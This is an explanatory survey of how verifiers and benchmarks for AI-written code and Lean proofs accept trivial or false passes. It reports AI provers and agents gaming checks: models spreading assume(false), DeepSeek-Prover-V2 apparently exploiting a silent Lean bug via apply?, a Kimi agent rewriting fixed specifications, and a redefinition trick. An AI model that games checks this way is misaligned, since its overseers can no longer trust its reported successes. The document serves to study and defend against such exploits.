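Here `unfold half` replaces the name with its definition, and `omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic.

### Five kinds of trivial pass

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for a language model writing both the code and the proof for a given specification. In the paper's experiments, a program ran the verifier on each answer and sent any error messages back to the model, which usually had five attempts.

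If the model also writes the specification, retrying favours weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy and the verifier accepts them just as readily. Each row below changes the Dafny function and leaves the other lines alone. Dafny accepts all five versions:

| Kind of trivial pass | Specification line | Code line |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition that is always true | `ensures r == r` | `{ r := 0; }` |
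| Precondition that nothing satisfies | `requires n < 0` | `{ r := 0; }` |
| Unproved assumption | `ensures r + r == n` | `{ assume {:axiom} false; r := 0; }` |
| Specification that restates the code | `ensures r == n / 3` | `{ r := n / 3; }` |
| Specification edited to fit the code | `ensures r + r <= n` | `{ r := 0; }` |

A correct verifier has to accept the always-true postcondition, the impossible precondition and the restated code, so all three fall in the specification gap. The impossible precondition is a case of vacuous satisfaction, because no natural number is below 0. Restating the code is harmless if the formula is right, but here the specification repeats the code's mistake.

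The unproved assumption falls in the checker gap. Dafny accepts an `assume` statement without proof, and a contradiction implies everything, so a program containing `assume false` can pass verification without meeting its postcondition. Programmers use `assume` while debugging, much as Lean users write `sorry`. The edited specification also falls in the checker gap if the program is supposed to satisfy the original.

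### How one false proof spread

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate 562 Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. The model wrote 256 candidate translations of each program, and a tree search used the verifier's error messages to try to repair those that failed. The system added accepted translations to a pool of examples that it drew on for later prompts, so it improved from round to round without any change to the model.

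False proofs could spread through the same pool of examples. The researchers ran the loop on 100 programs without their usual filters. At first, only one translation contained `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept any code. That translation became an example for later prompts, and soon the model was using `assume(false)` in all its programs. After the researchers fixed this, the model began using trivial specifications and rare debugging statements, such as one that permits infinite loops.

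The full system uses three filters. A text search rejects `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and a marker that makes Verus skip a function. A language model then compares each translated specification with the Dafny original. Finally, the system prompts the model to write a trivial program that satisfies the translated specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of 32 attempts passes the verifier, the system discards the translation.

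This process left 247 translated programs and 579 pairs, each consisting of a specification and a trivial program that satisfied it. The number of pairs doesn't give a rate of faulty specifications, because the loop ran many times and could produce several for the same program.

One translation that Aggarwal and colleagues print as an example of success passed the filters with the wrong specification. The Dafny original defines R(0) = 0, and then R(n) = R(n−1) − n if R(n−1) is greater than n, and R(n−1) + n otherwise. The first five values are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 2. The translated specification requires n(n + 1)/2, which gives the same values up to n = 3 but 10 instead of 2 at n = 4. The generated code computes this formula, so Verus correctly verifies it.

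### Rules against trivial passes

Benchmarks for verified code need similar protection, or their scores mean little. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, illustrate the problem with a task from FVAPPS, an earlier set of 4,715 Lean tasks with specifications written by a language model. The task is to find the cheapest way to win an election when some voters want money and others will vote for a candidate if enough other people do. The specification requires the cost to be at least zero, which is true of every natural number, and sets an upper bound. It also includes two easy cases in which the answer is 0. A program that always returns 0 meets all these requirements. *CLEVER* presents this program as a deliberate demonstration.

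Their own benchmark, CLEVER, has 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, assembled 189 Lean tasks, partly from student coursework. The vericoding benchmark is much larger, with 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them translated by language models. The three use different rules:

| Benchmark | Main rules against trivial passes |
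|---|---|
| VERINA | At least two authors reviewed each task. Reference specifications must reject a set of wrong outputs, and nobody can use them directly as code. |
| CLEVER | People wrote a reference specification for each task. The model writes its own without seeing the reference, proves the two equivalent, and then proves its code against the reference. |
| Vericoding | The model can't edit the specification. A script rejects `assume(false)`, `sorry` and similar shortcuts, and Dafny and Verus hide some definitions from the code. |

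The wrong outputs in VERINA's negative tests differ slightly from the correct ones. When the task is to remove the element at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification must reject [1, 2, 4], which is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an earlier element, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes a later one. The median task has 12 negative tests, including some with inputs that the precondition should exclude.

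CLEVER also tries to stop models from copying code out of the specification. For the task of adding x and y, the reference specification requires result − x − y = 0, so x + y does not appear in it. In another task, which asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum below a limit, GPT-4o copied the condition from a version of the specification that Lean could execute. A task solved by copying does not test reasoning, but the copying does not harm a user whose specification is correct.

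### Successes against weak specifications

Bursuc and colleagues tried nine models on most of their tasks. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The researchers then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. About 9% of those inspected had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones. Because the sample included as many examples from small sources as from large ones, these two percentages are only a rough guide to the whole benchmark.

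Some of the translation errors came from missing definitions. In one Dafny specification, several helper functions had no body. The model that translated it into Verus filled them in with default values, so the function that should have checked whether an input was valid always returned "true".

A weak specification from CLEVER led to the clearest case. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. For every x, the specification required

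x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ input ∧ x occurs exactly once in result),

and it also required the result to be in ascending order. A model returned the empty list for every input and proved that this was correct. No x is in the empty list, so the left side is always false. No x occurs exactly once in it either, so the right side is false too. The author presumably meant that the result should contain the same values as the input, and separately that each should occur once.

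This case is spontaneous, but it does not show that the model ignored what people wanted. The model received only the formal specification, without a description in words or the task's tests, so little indicated that the result should keep the input's values. Bursuc and colleagues describe such answers as correct solutions to a different task from the one intended.

### An audit of CLEVER

CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it, but Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

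The audit used three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Of the 80 errors, 48 were slips in writing Lean. In 15 specifications, "P and Q" appeared where "if P then Q" was needed. For example, no function could satisfy a halving specification that required "n is even and r + r = n" for every n, because the requirement fails at n = 3. Another 12 had mistakes in operator precedence, so Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than intended. Misreadings of the task were also common.

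The agents often proved code correct against the faulty references anyway:

| Agent's model | Programs proved correct | Of these, on tasks with a faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 |

Nearly a third of the accepted programs were therefore proved correct against a faulty specification. (One of the tasks counted here had a faulty helper definition instead.) The share of programs that misbehave is probably lower, because a program can satisfy a specification that is too weak and still do what people wanted. Claude passed more often when the error weakened the specification, succeeding on 13 of 17 such tasks compared with 21 of the other 64 faulty ones.

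The equivalence proofs that were meant to protect CLEVER had a loophole of their own. To show that specifications P and Q are equivalent, a model has to prove

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)),

where f is a program and x an input. If no program satisfies P on every input, and none satisfies Q, both sides are false for every f and the theorem holds. The two specifications may otherwise have nothing in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q separately for each input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them.

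The audit also found that, in early runs, the Kimi agent often changed parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone. For example, it added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove, or rewrote a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers then added a check that restores the original text and tells the agent to continue. They give no count of the edits, so the rate is unknown.

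By the models' own assessment, the specifications they wrote were better than the reference specifications. Claude found its own specification at fault on 10 of 161 tasks with a simple prompt and on 2 with more guidance. Most of the mistakes were missing constraints. The researchers inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable, but nobody outside the team reviewed them, whereas the CLEVER team had reviewed the findings about the reference specifications.

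Requiring equivalence to one reference can also reject good specifications. On 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reasonable reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference.

Finding proofs has become much less of an obstacle. In 2025, the best result on CLEVER was 1 of 161 tasks completed from start to finish, and OpenAI's o3 proved only 4.9% of VERINA's theorems in one attempt. The 2026 agents, with more time and better tools, completed up to 59 of CLEVER's tasks. The GPT-5.4 agent proved its code correct on 72 of the 78 tasks without known faults. When Claude reported that a proof against a reference was impossible, it attributed the problem to the specification in 42 of 48 cases.

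VERINA has fared better so far. In an earlier trial, Sosso and colleagues found 6 faulty entries, some with errors in the reference code rather than the specification. The trial may have missed others, because it only attempted proofs, and on CLEVER the proof stage exposed only about half of the faulty references.

### Defects outside the proof

Verified software can also fail in places its proofs don't cover. In two examples from 2026, people had left something out of the specification or the checking, and no optimizer was searching for a way around the checker.

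lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean, with proofs about its compression code. In April 2026 a researcher tested it by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. The researcher found no error in the proved code but two defects elsewhere. The part that reads archive files could run out of memory and crash, and nobody had specified or verified that part. The other defect was a buffer overflow, a write beyond the memory set aside for some data, in Lean's runtime. The runtime is the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run. It is separate from the kernel, so the overflow did not cast doubt on any proof.

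Programmers disagreed about whether this counted as a bug in a verified program. Some argued that every theorem about lean-zip was still true. Others replied that users run the whole program, and a crash or an overflow harms them wherever it comes from. Both points are correct. The proofs concern a model of the compression code, while the program's safety also depends on the parser, the runtime and the compiler.

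The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company CE Labs, was more hostile. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. In one, a counter could wrap around to zero, causing the software to reuse a number that must never repeat during encryption. CE Labs replied on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. It said one of the defects was in a fallback for a platform-specific instruction and another was in an unverified wrapper. It also accused its critics of acting in bad faith.

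Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a standard key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. One is in the specification of decompression, which should compute 3329·x / 2^d rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead adds 1664, the right constant for the compression function just above it. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong on every input for every d in use. This slightly overstates the error, since the specification still gives 0 for x = 0 at d = 11.

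The second error is that the specification of encryption omits a conversion between two representations of a polynomial. The third is a lemma, apparently copied from the 1-bit version, which states that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit.

In the first two cases, the code that runs is correct but the specification is wrong, so checking the proof should have exposed the error. The default build accepts the relevant modules without checking their proofs, and it skips the module with the false lemma because checking it is slow. CE Labs' documentation nevertheless listed those modules as fully verified.

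CE Labs' statement is correct if "verified code" means the code that runs, because none of the three errors makes that code misbehave. But its documentation wrongly listed proofs as complete when the default build had never checked them.

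## Theorem statements that differ from the intended mathematics

People stating theorems in Lean make the same kinds of mistakes that appear in CLEVER's reference specifications. These mistakes produce misformalizations, which are formal statements that differ from the intended mathematics, and they can make the formal version of an unsolved problem easy to solve.

Formal statements of open problems are especially prone to such errors. Someone who formalizes a known theorem together with its proof will usually notice a mistake in the statement when the proof fails. An open problem has no proof, so its statement isn't tested this way until a person or a machine tries to solve the problem.

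### Three levels of misformalization

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, which mathematicians add to and AI systems try to solve. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, divide the project's misformalizations into three levels, according to where the mistake began:

- Translation: the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it.
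- Underspecified: the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details.
- Source: the informal statement itself is not what its author intended.

A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green gives a simple example of the second level. Take two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and add every member of A to every member of B. Must at least one of the sums be composite, meaning a product of two smaller numbers? Without Lean's type annotations, the first formal version was

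```
∀ N ≥ 1, ∀ A ⊆ Icc 1 N, ∀ B ⊆ Icc 1 N,
  N ^ 0.49 ≤ A.card → N ^ 0.49 ≤ B.card →
    ∃ m ∈ A + B, m.Composite
```

Here `Icc 1 N` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to N, and `A.card` is the number of members of A. The statement is false for N = 1, because both sets must then be {1} and their only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could answer Green's question with "no" by checking this case alone. The correction replaces `∀ N ≥ 1` with `∀ᶠ N in atTop`, which means "for all sufficiently large N". This condition was implicit in Green's text.

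The faulty statement was too strong. Unlike an overly strict synthesis specification, it can still produce a result, because a prover allowed to submit a disproof gets credit for refuting a statement that nobody believed.

Firsching and colleagues classified 291 misformalizations that the project had fixed:

| Level | Type of error | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misreading or omitting part of the text | 140 (48%) | Asking for a graph on one fixed set of vertices when the problem allowed any set |
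| Translation | Overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) | Requiring all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including those above its degree |
| Translation | Syntax | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket that applied "equals infinity" to each term of a sequence and not to its limit |
| Underspecified | Unstated conventions | 23 (8%) | Green's problem |
| Source | Copying errors in the literature | 15 (5%) | "Equal to" where an earlier paper had "at most" |
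| Source | Mathematical errors | 1 (0.3%) | A missing upper bound |

In the example about odd coefficients, the faulty definition required every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" was vacuously true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

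Problem 728 of the mathematician Paul Erdős was printed without an upper bound on a + b. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than C log n and neither a nor b is too small compared with n. If "too small" means less than some fraction of n, the printed version has the trivial solution a = b = n. Both products are then n!·n!, and 2n is larger than n + C log n for every large n. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is slightly larger than C.

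### How common the errors are

Counts of fixes don't give an error rate. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Formal Conjectures had merged 511 misformalization fixes by 2 October 2026, and gives its size as 3,604 statements. Firsching and colleagues count 7,559 statements, but this includes 2,752 tests and supporting lemmas, which the project's website hides by default. The two papers evidently count differently, and neither explains its total for fixes in enough detail to reconcile the two totals.

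Audits of fixed samples are more informative. Firsching and colleagues checked 100 random statements from the collection, excluding open problems, and found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof might earn undeserved credit. Because 43 of the 100 were tests or supporting lemmas, the error rate for research problems could be quite different.

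Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed each one by hand. AI models later audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the Lean version matched the paper but the published theorem lacked an assumption. One theorem gives a bound proportional to log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. The bound fails for ℓ = 1 because log 1 is zero, so the theorem needs ℓ ≥ 2. The team corrected all of these before releasing the dataset.

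Misformalizations are much more common among the problems that AI provers solve than in the collection as a whole. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, on Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues write that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations". This is to be expected, because a faulty version of an open problem is often much easier than the real one. Suppose 20 of a collection's 1,000 open problems have accidentally easy statements, and a prover solves all 20 but only 1% of the others. Two thirds of its roughly 30 successes would then be misformalizations, compared with 2% of the collection.

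AlphaProof found one such solution while the project was drafting Erdős problem 918. The problem asks for a very large graph that needs infinitely many colours, while every subgraph of a certain smaller infinite size needs only countably many. The project's source said that these subgraphs need exactly a countable infinity of colours, but a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal said at most that many. Commenters on a website about Erdős's problems found a trivial solution to the "exactly" version for ordinary subgraphs, and AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs, which keep all the edges between the chosen vertices. The project then changed "equal to" to "at most". This spontaneous case began with a copying error, not with Lean.

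### A proof from a false hypothesis

A misformalized hypothesis can make a competition problem trivial too. One problem in miniF2F, a standard set of such problems in Lean, is to show that (⁴√11)^(6x+2) = 121/25 if (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5. On paper, the proof takes one line. Squaring the given value yields 1/25, and multiplying that by (⁴√11)^8 = 121 yields 121/25.

The Lean version expresses the fourth root of 11 as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`. Lean interprets the 1 and the 4 in the exponent as natural numbers, and natural-number division rounds down, so 1 / 4 is 0 and the expression equals 11⁰ = 1. The hypothesis then becomes 1 = 1/5, which is false, so the theorem is vacuously true.

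In a discussion of DeepSeek's new benchmark on the Lean community's forum (Rute 2025, *ProverBench*), Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved a miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction from its hypothesis. Another prover, Kimina-Prover, had failed to solve the problem. Zhu suggested that DeepSeek's model may have learned to recognize and exploit such errors in problem statements during reinforcement learning.

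The proof is a documented, spontaneous case, but it is weak evidence for Zhu's suggestion. The faulty theorem's conclusion, 1 = 121/25, is also false, so any proof must use the contradiction in the hypotheses. A prover that tried everything would also end up using it. Testing whether training had taught the model to look for faulty hypotheses would require problems that have both a legitimate proof and a shortcut.

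Participants found many more errors in ProverBench, the new benchmark. About a third of its files used `axiom`, often incorrectly. One problem was about a linear function T from pairs of integers to integers with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declared these values as axioms about an arbitrary linear T, which asserts that every linear function has them. The zero function does not, and Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from the first axiom in one line. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of these problems by deriving a contradiction from the axioms, which would inflate its score, but nobody in the discussion showed that it had.

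Other mistakes made problems impossible to prove. One theorem was supposed to state that 4kxy − 1 never divides x^m + y^n, but an undeclared variable turned it into the false claim that 4kxy − 1 divides no positive integer. On a benchmark that asks only for proofs, a prover cannot exploit such an error and loses a point.

### Which version Erdős meant

Erdős left more than a thousand open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean statement of problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before people got excited, someone who knew the problem had to confirm that the Lean statement was right.

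The problem is about sums of powers. Choose several different bases d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of three numbers, one for each base, where each number is either zero or a sum of distinct powers of its base.

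A copy of Bloom's problem page on primereboot.pages.dev gives two versions of the question. In the easier one, the powers start at d⁰ = 1, so every base can contribute a 1. In the harder one, they start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1, and the bases must not all share a common factor, because every sum would then be a multiple of it. Erdős and three co-authors conjectured the harder version in 1996 and proved it for the bases 3, 4 and 7. The following year, Erdős asked only the easier version in two problem collections.

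Aristotle proved the easier version. Bloom confirmed that the proof correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but he put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition. He speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. He noted, as weak evidence against this, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

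According to Firsching and colleagues, the Lean statement also included an extra hypothesis by mistake. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then doesn't cover cases where the hypothesis fails. Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the same proof works without it. The remaining disagreement is about what Erdős wanted, and no change to the Lean code could settle it.

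Problem 978 was underspecified, but its readers could repair the statement. Let f be a polynomial of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor into polynomials of lower degree. The problem on the website was to determine whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is not divisible by the (k − 2)-th power of any prime.

An early Lean version from Google DeepMind covered every degree k above 2. For k = 3, it asks whether f(n) is 1-power-free, or divisible by no prime, for infinitely many n. Only 1 and −1 have this property, and a cubic polynomial takes each of these values at most three times, so the answer is trivially no.

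A different problem arises when the degree is a power of two, because every value of the polynomial may then be divisible by a high power of 2. Erdős had already noticed this in 1953, according to primereboot.pages.dev. The polynomial n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 8, for example, has degree 4 and does not factor, but all of its values are multiples of 8, so none is squarefree.

The later version from Google DeepMind requires a degree above 3 that is not a power of two. Firsching and colleagues add that the website's revised question also requires that no (k − 2)-th power of a prime divide every value of f. The restriction on degrees excludes n⁴ + 2, which the website asks about specifically, so that question needs a separate statement. People found these gaps while trying to state the problem in Lean. No prover is reported to have exploited them, so problem 978 is not a documented case in the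 sense used here.

### Nine results on seven problems

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, has a language model edit marked regions of a Lean file and sends it Lean's error messages after each change. The strongest version also passes smaller steps to AlphaProof and keeps a ranked pool of partial proofs to build on. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports running the system on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026. The system solved nine, and after each success experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement was faithful to the original problem.

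A faithful statement can still express a side question. The collection lists parts and variants of a problem separately, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine results to seven problems:

| Erdős problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Is the problem now solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself | Yes |
| 26 | A weaker conjecture by another mathematician, which it disproved, so the original is false too | Yes |
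| 741 | Both parts, under one reading of "density" | Marked as solved, but another reading is open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | No |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | No |

Two earlier versions were misformalizations because "density" has several meanings, but none of these nine final statements was. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share keeps swinging between 20% and 40%, the limit does not exist, so the set has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 20% and an upper density of 40%.

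The first Lean versions of problem 125 and the first part of problem 741 used natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus solved both. The mathematicians then changed "density" to "lower density" in problem 125 and to "upper density" in problem 741, and the system solved them again. The change reversed the answer to problem 741, which asks whether a set A whose pairwise sums have positive density can be split into two parts that both keep this property. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the system disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version of problem 741 is still open.

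Problem 57 on Green's list is an even clearer case. It asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for functions with real values. Green, who posed the problem, then told the researchers that he had meant functions with complex values, and the system could not settle that version at first. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on the group of integers modulo 3. The researchers stated in Lean that this example refutes the conjecture, and the system proved it.

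Adamczewski and Bloom tried to keep side questions out of their own benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. Where a problem contained several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The best of five AI systems solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none.

### The same gap without Lean

Many of these ambiguities exist before anyone opens Lean. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, also a language model, passed 212 answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, could grade 200 of them:

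| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a problem other than the one Erdős had posed. Eight of the remaining 13 had solutions already in the literature.

In most of the 50, Aletheia misread a technical term. Bloom's website explains which definitions it uses, but Aletheia did not have this information and often picked another valid meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75, but the team learned only from outside experts that the formulation Erdős had published was flawed.

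These cases involve no formal specification, and no proof checker accepted the answers. The 79% also can't be compared directly with any figure from Lean, because Aletheia interpreted each problem itself while solving it, whereas a Lean prover works from a fixed statement. Still, the result suggests that for loosely worded problems, much of the specification gap comes from the informal text.

Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with flawed or misread problems. That is true of checking the proof, but writing the statement in Lean helps somewhat, because somebody must choose a definition of "density" or "complete" before the search begins, and others can read and correct that choice. Problem 978 improved in this way.

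### Statements that held up

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), to which mathematicians contribute sequences and conjectures about them. A language model wrote the Lean statements, and the prover first had to show that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first terms. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven.

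*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a review of all 44 solved conjectures that found no misformalizations. The wording also allows that reviewers discarded faulty ones before arriving at 44, so the result does not show that the error rate is zero. Adamczewski expects the risk to be fairly low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which need few definitions. When he gave the same 492 statements to newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. He did not review those statements, and thinks it likely that some of the 492 are misformalized and easier than intended.

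The *Annals* statements provide stronger evidence, because many provers have since worked on them. By 2 October 2026, about six weeks after the statements appeared on a public leaderboard, AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Browning and colleagues report that nobody had found another misformalization since the release. By then, the statements had gone through expert review and several AI audits, far more care than most benchmarks receive.

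Formal Conjectures has also helped confirm major results. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map scales volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge later announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way to describe it with complex coordinates. The collection already contained Lean statements of both problems, and formal proofs against those statements confirmed both results.

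Both statements came before the proofs, so neither could have been chosen to match what its proof establishes. Someone who writes a statement after finding a proof may do this, even without noticing. Both problems also have precise, well-known formulations that specialists have used for decades, unlike a question that Erdős mentioned once in a problem collection.

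## Proofs accepted through hidden assumptions and missing checks

Even if a theorem is stated faithfully, the submitted proof may not prove it. Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs, but teams that train or score AI provers often use a script that reads Lean's output to determine whether a problem counts as solved. If the script doesn't detect an unproved assumption, or a theorem that never reached the kernel, it accepts a submission that doesn't prove the theorem.

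### Five layers of checking

Several checks can stand between a submitted proof and the verdict "proved", and each misses something:

| Layer | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Looks for the word `sorry` in the file | Declared axioms, and tactics that insert the placeholder themselves |
| Compilation | Builds the file and reads Lean's errors and warnings | Declared axioms, and any warning that Lean fails to print |
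| Axiom list | Runs `#print axioms` and allows only the three standard axioms | A changed statement, and data that custom code has corrupted |
| Kernel replay | Sends the compiled declarations through the kernel again | A changed statement, extra axioms, and a theorem that is absent from the compiled file |
| Comparison | Confirms that the submission proves a trusted copy of the statement | A mistake in the trusted copy |

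The last layer matters most when the submission can change the meaning of the statement. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's forum, David Xu posted a file that redefines the name of the square-root function so that √x is x, then proves 2 = √2 in one step. The proof uses no axioms and contains no error for the kernel to reject, because under the new definition the theorem means 2 = 2. SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a reference file, rejected it because the two statements had different elaborated forms.

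On the forum, Leni Aniva suggested adding an option to the file itself that would forbid new axioms from that line on. Mario Carneiro replied that a prover could learn to switch the option off. A check is therefore safer if it runs outside anything the prover can edit. The Kimi agent in the CLEVER audit had already made unauthorized edits, rewriting specifications that it was supposed to leave alone.

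### DeepSeek's 49 problems

On 30 April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition. The best earlier result in their comparison was 8 of 644.

The smaller 7B model also solved 13 problems that the larger one did not. Ren and colleagues discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", noting that the 7B model often used library functions about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. They printed two examples in an appendix. During training, each candidate proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0 if it didn't.

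The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out on the forum that both proofs in the appendix used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, added that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the rival Kimina project's checker, which classified it as using `sorry`. One of the 439 solutions to miniF2F problems that DeepSeek had released also contained `apply?`.

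The `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry` so that users don't get an error about a goal they are still working on. The word `sorry` never appears in the file, but Lean normally warns that the proof uses it.

Thomas Zhu traced the missing warning to a fault in Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used. Lean has a special form of the placeholder for places where it has already reported an error, which suppresses messages that would only repeat the problem. In version 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted this special form without reporting an error first. If the proof also left the level of a type unresolved, Lean dropped the theorem without printing an error or warning, and the kernel never checked the proof. The functions about cardinal numbers introduced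 this kind of unresolved level.

A script that read only Lean's messages would count such a theorem as proved. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, confirmed that its checking script relied on warning messages and said that the new version should use the same mechanism. Zhu concluded that the first appendix example used cardinal numbers to exploit the environment. The second example still puzzled him. He could not get it to compile as printed, perhaps because the appendix had lost its indentation.

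Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which checks would have caught the fault. Neither compilation nor kernel replay alone would have, because the compiled file did not contain the theorem. Asking for the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Comparison with a reference also works. SafeVerify and an autograder that Rob Lewis wrote to mark students' homework both reported that the theorem was missing.

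While investigating, Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19.0 that made `#print axioms` report that an unproved false theorem depended on no axioms. Lean still printed an error during compilation, unlike in the DeepSeek case, where the axiom list revealed a problem that the build had missed. No one found a prover that had used the Lean 4.19.0 fault.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says the `apply?` fault was fixed in Lean 4.20.0, but tests on the forum reproduced it only up to version 4.12.0. Version 4.20.0 may instead be the one that fixed the second fault. The paper also says that Comparator, the Lean developers' comparison tool, does not address the `apply?` fault. This seems to conflict with the forum's tests, in which two simpler comparison tools caught it.

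### Whether the model learned the trick

Zhu first thought the combination of `apply?` and the unresolved type was a coincidence, but changed his mind after seeing the 7B model bring in cardinal numbers for no apparent mathematical reason. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, argued that any prover trained by reinforcement learning will repeat an exploit once it finds one, because it receives the same reward as for a correct proof.

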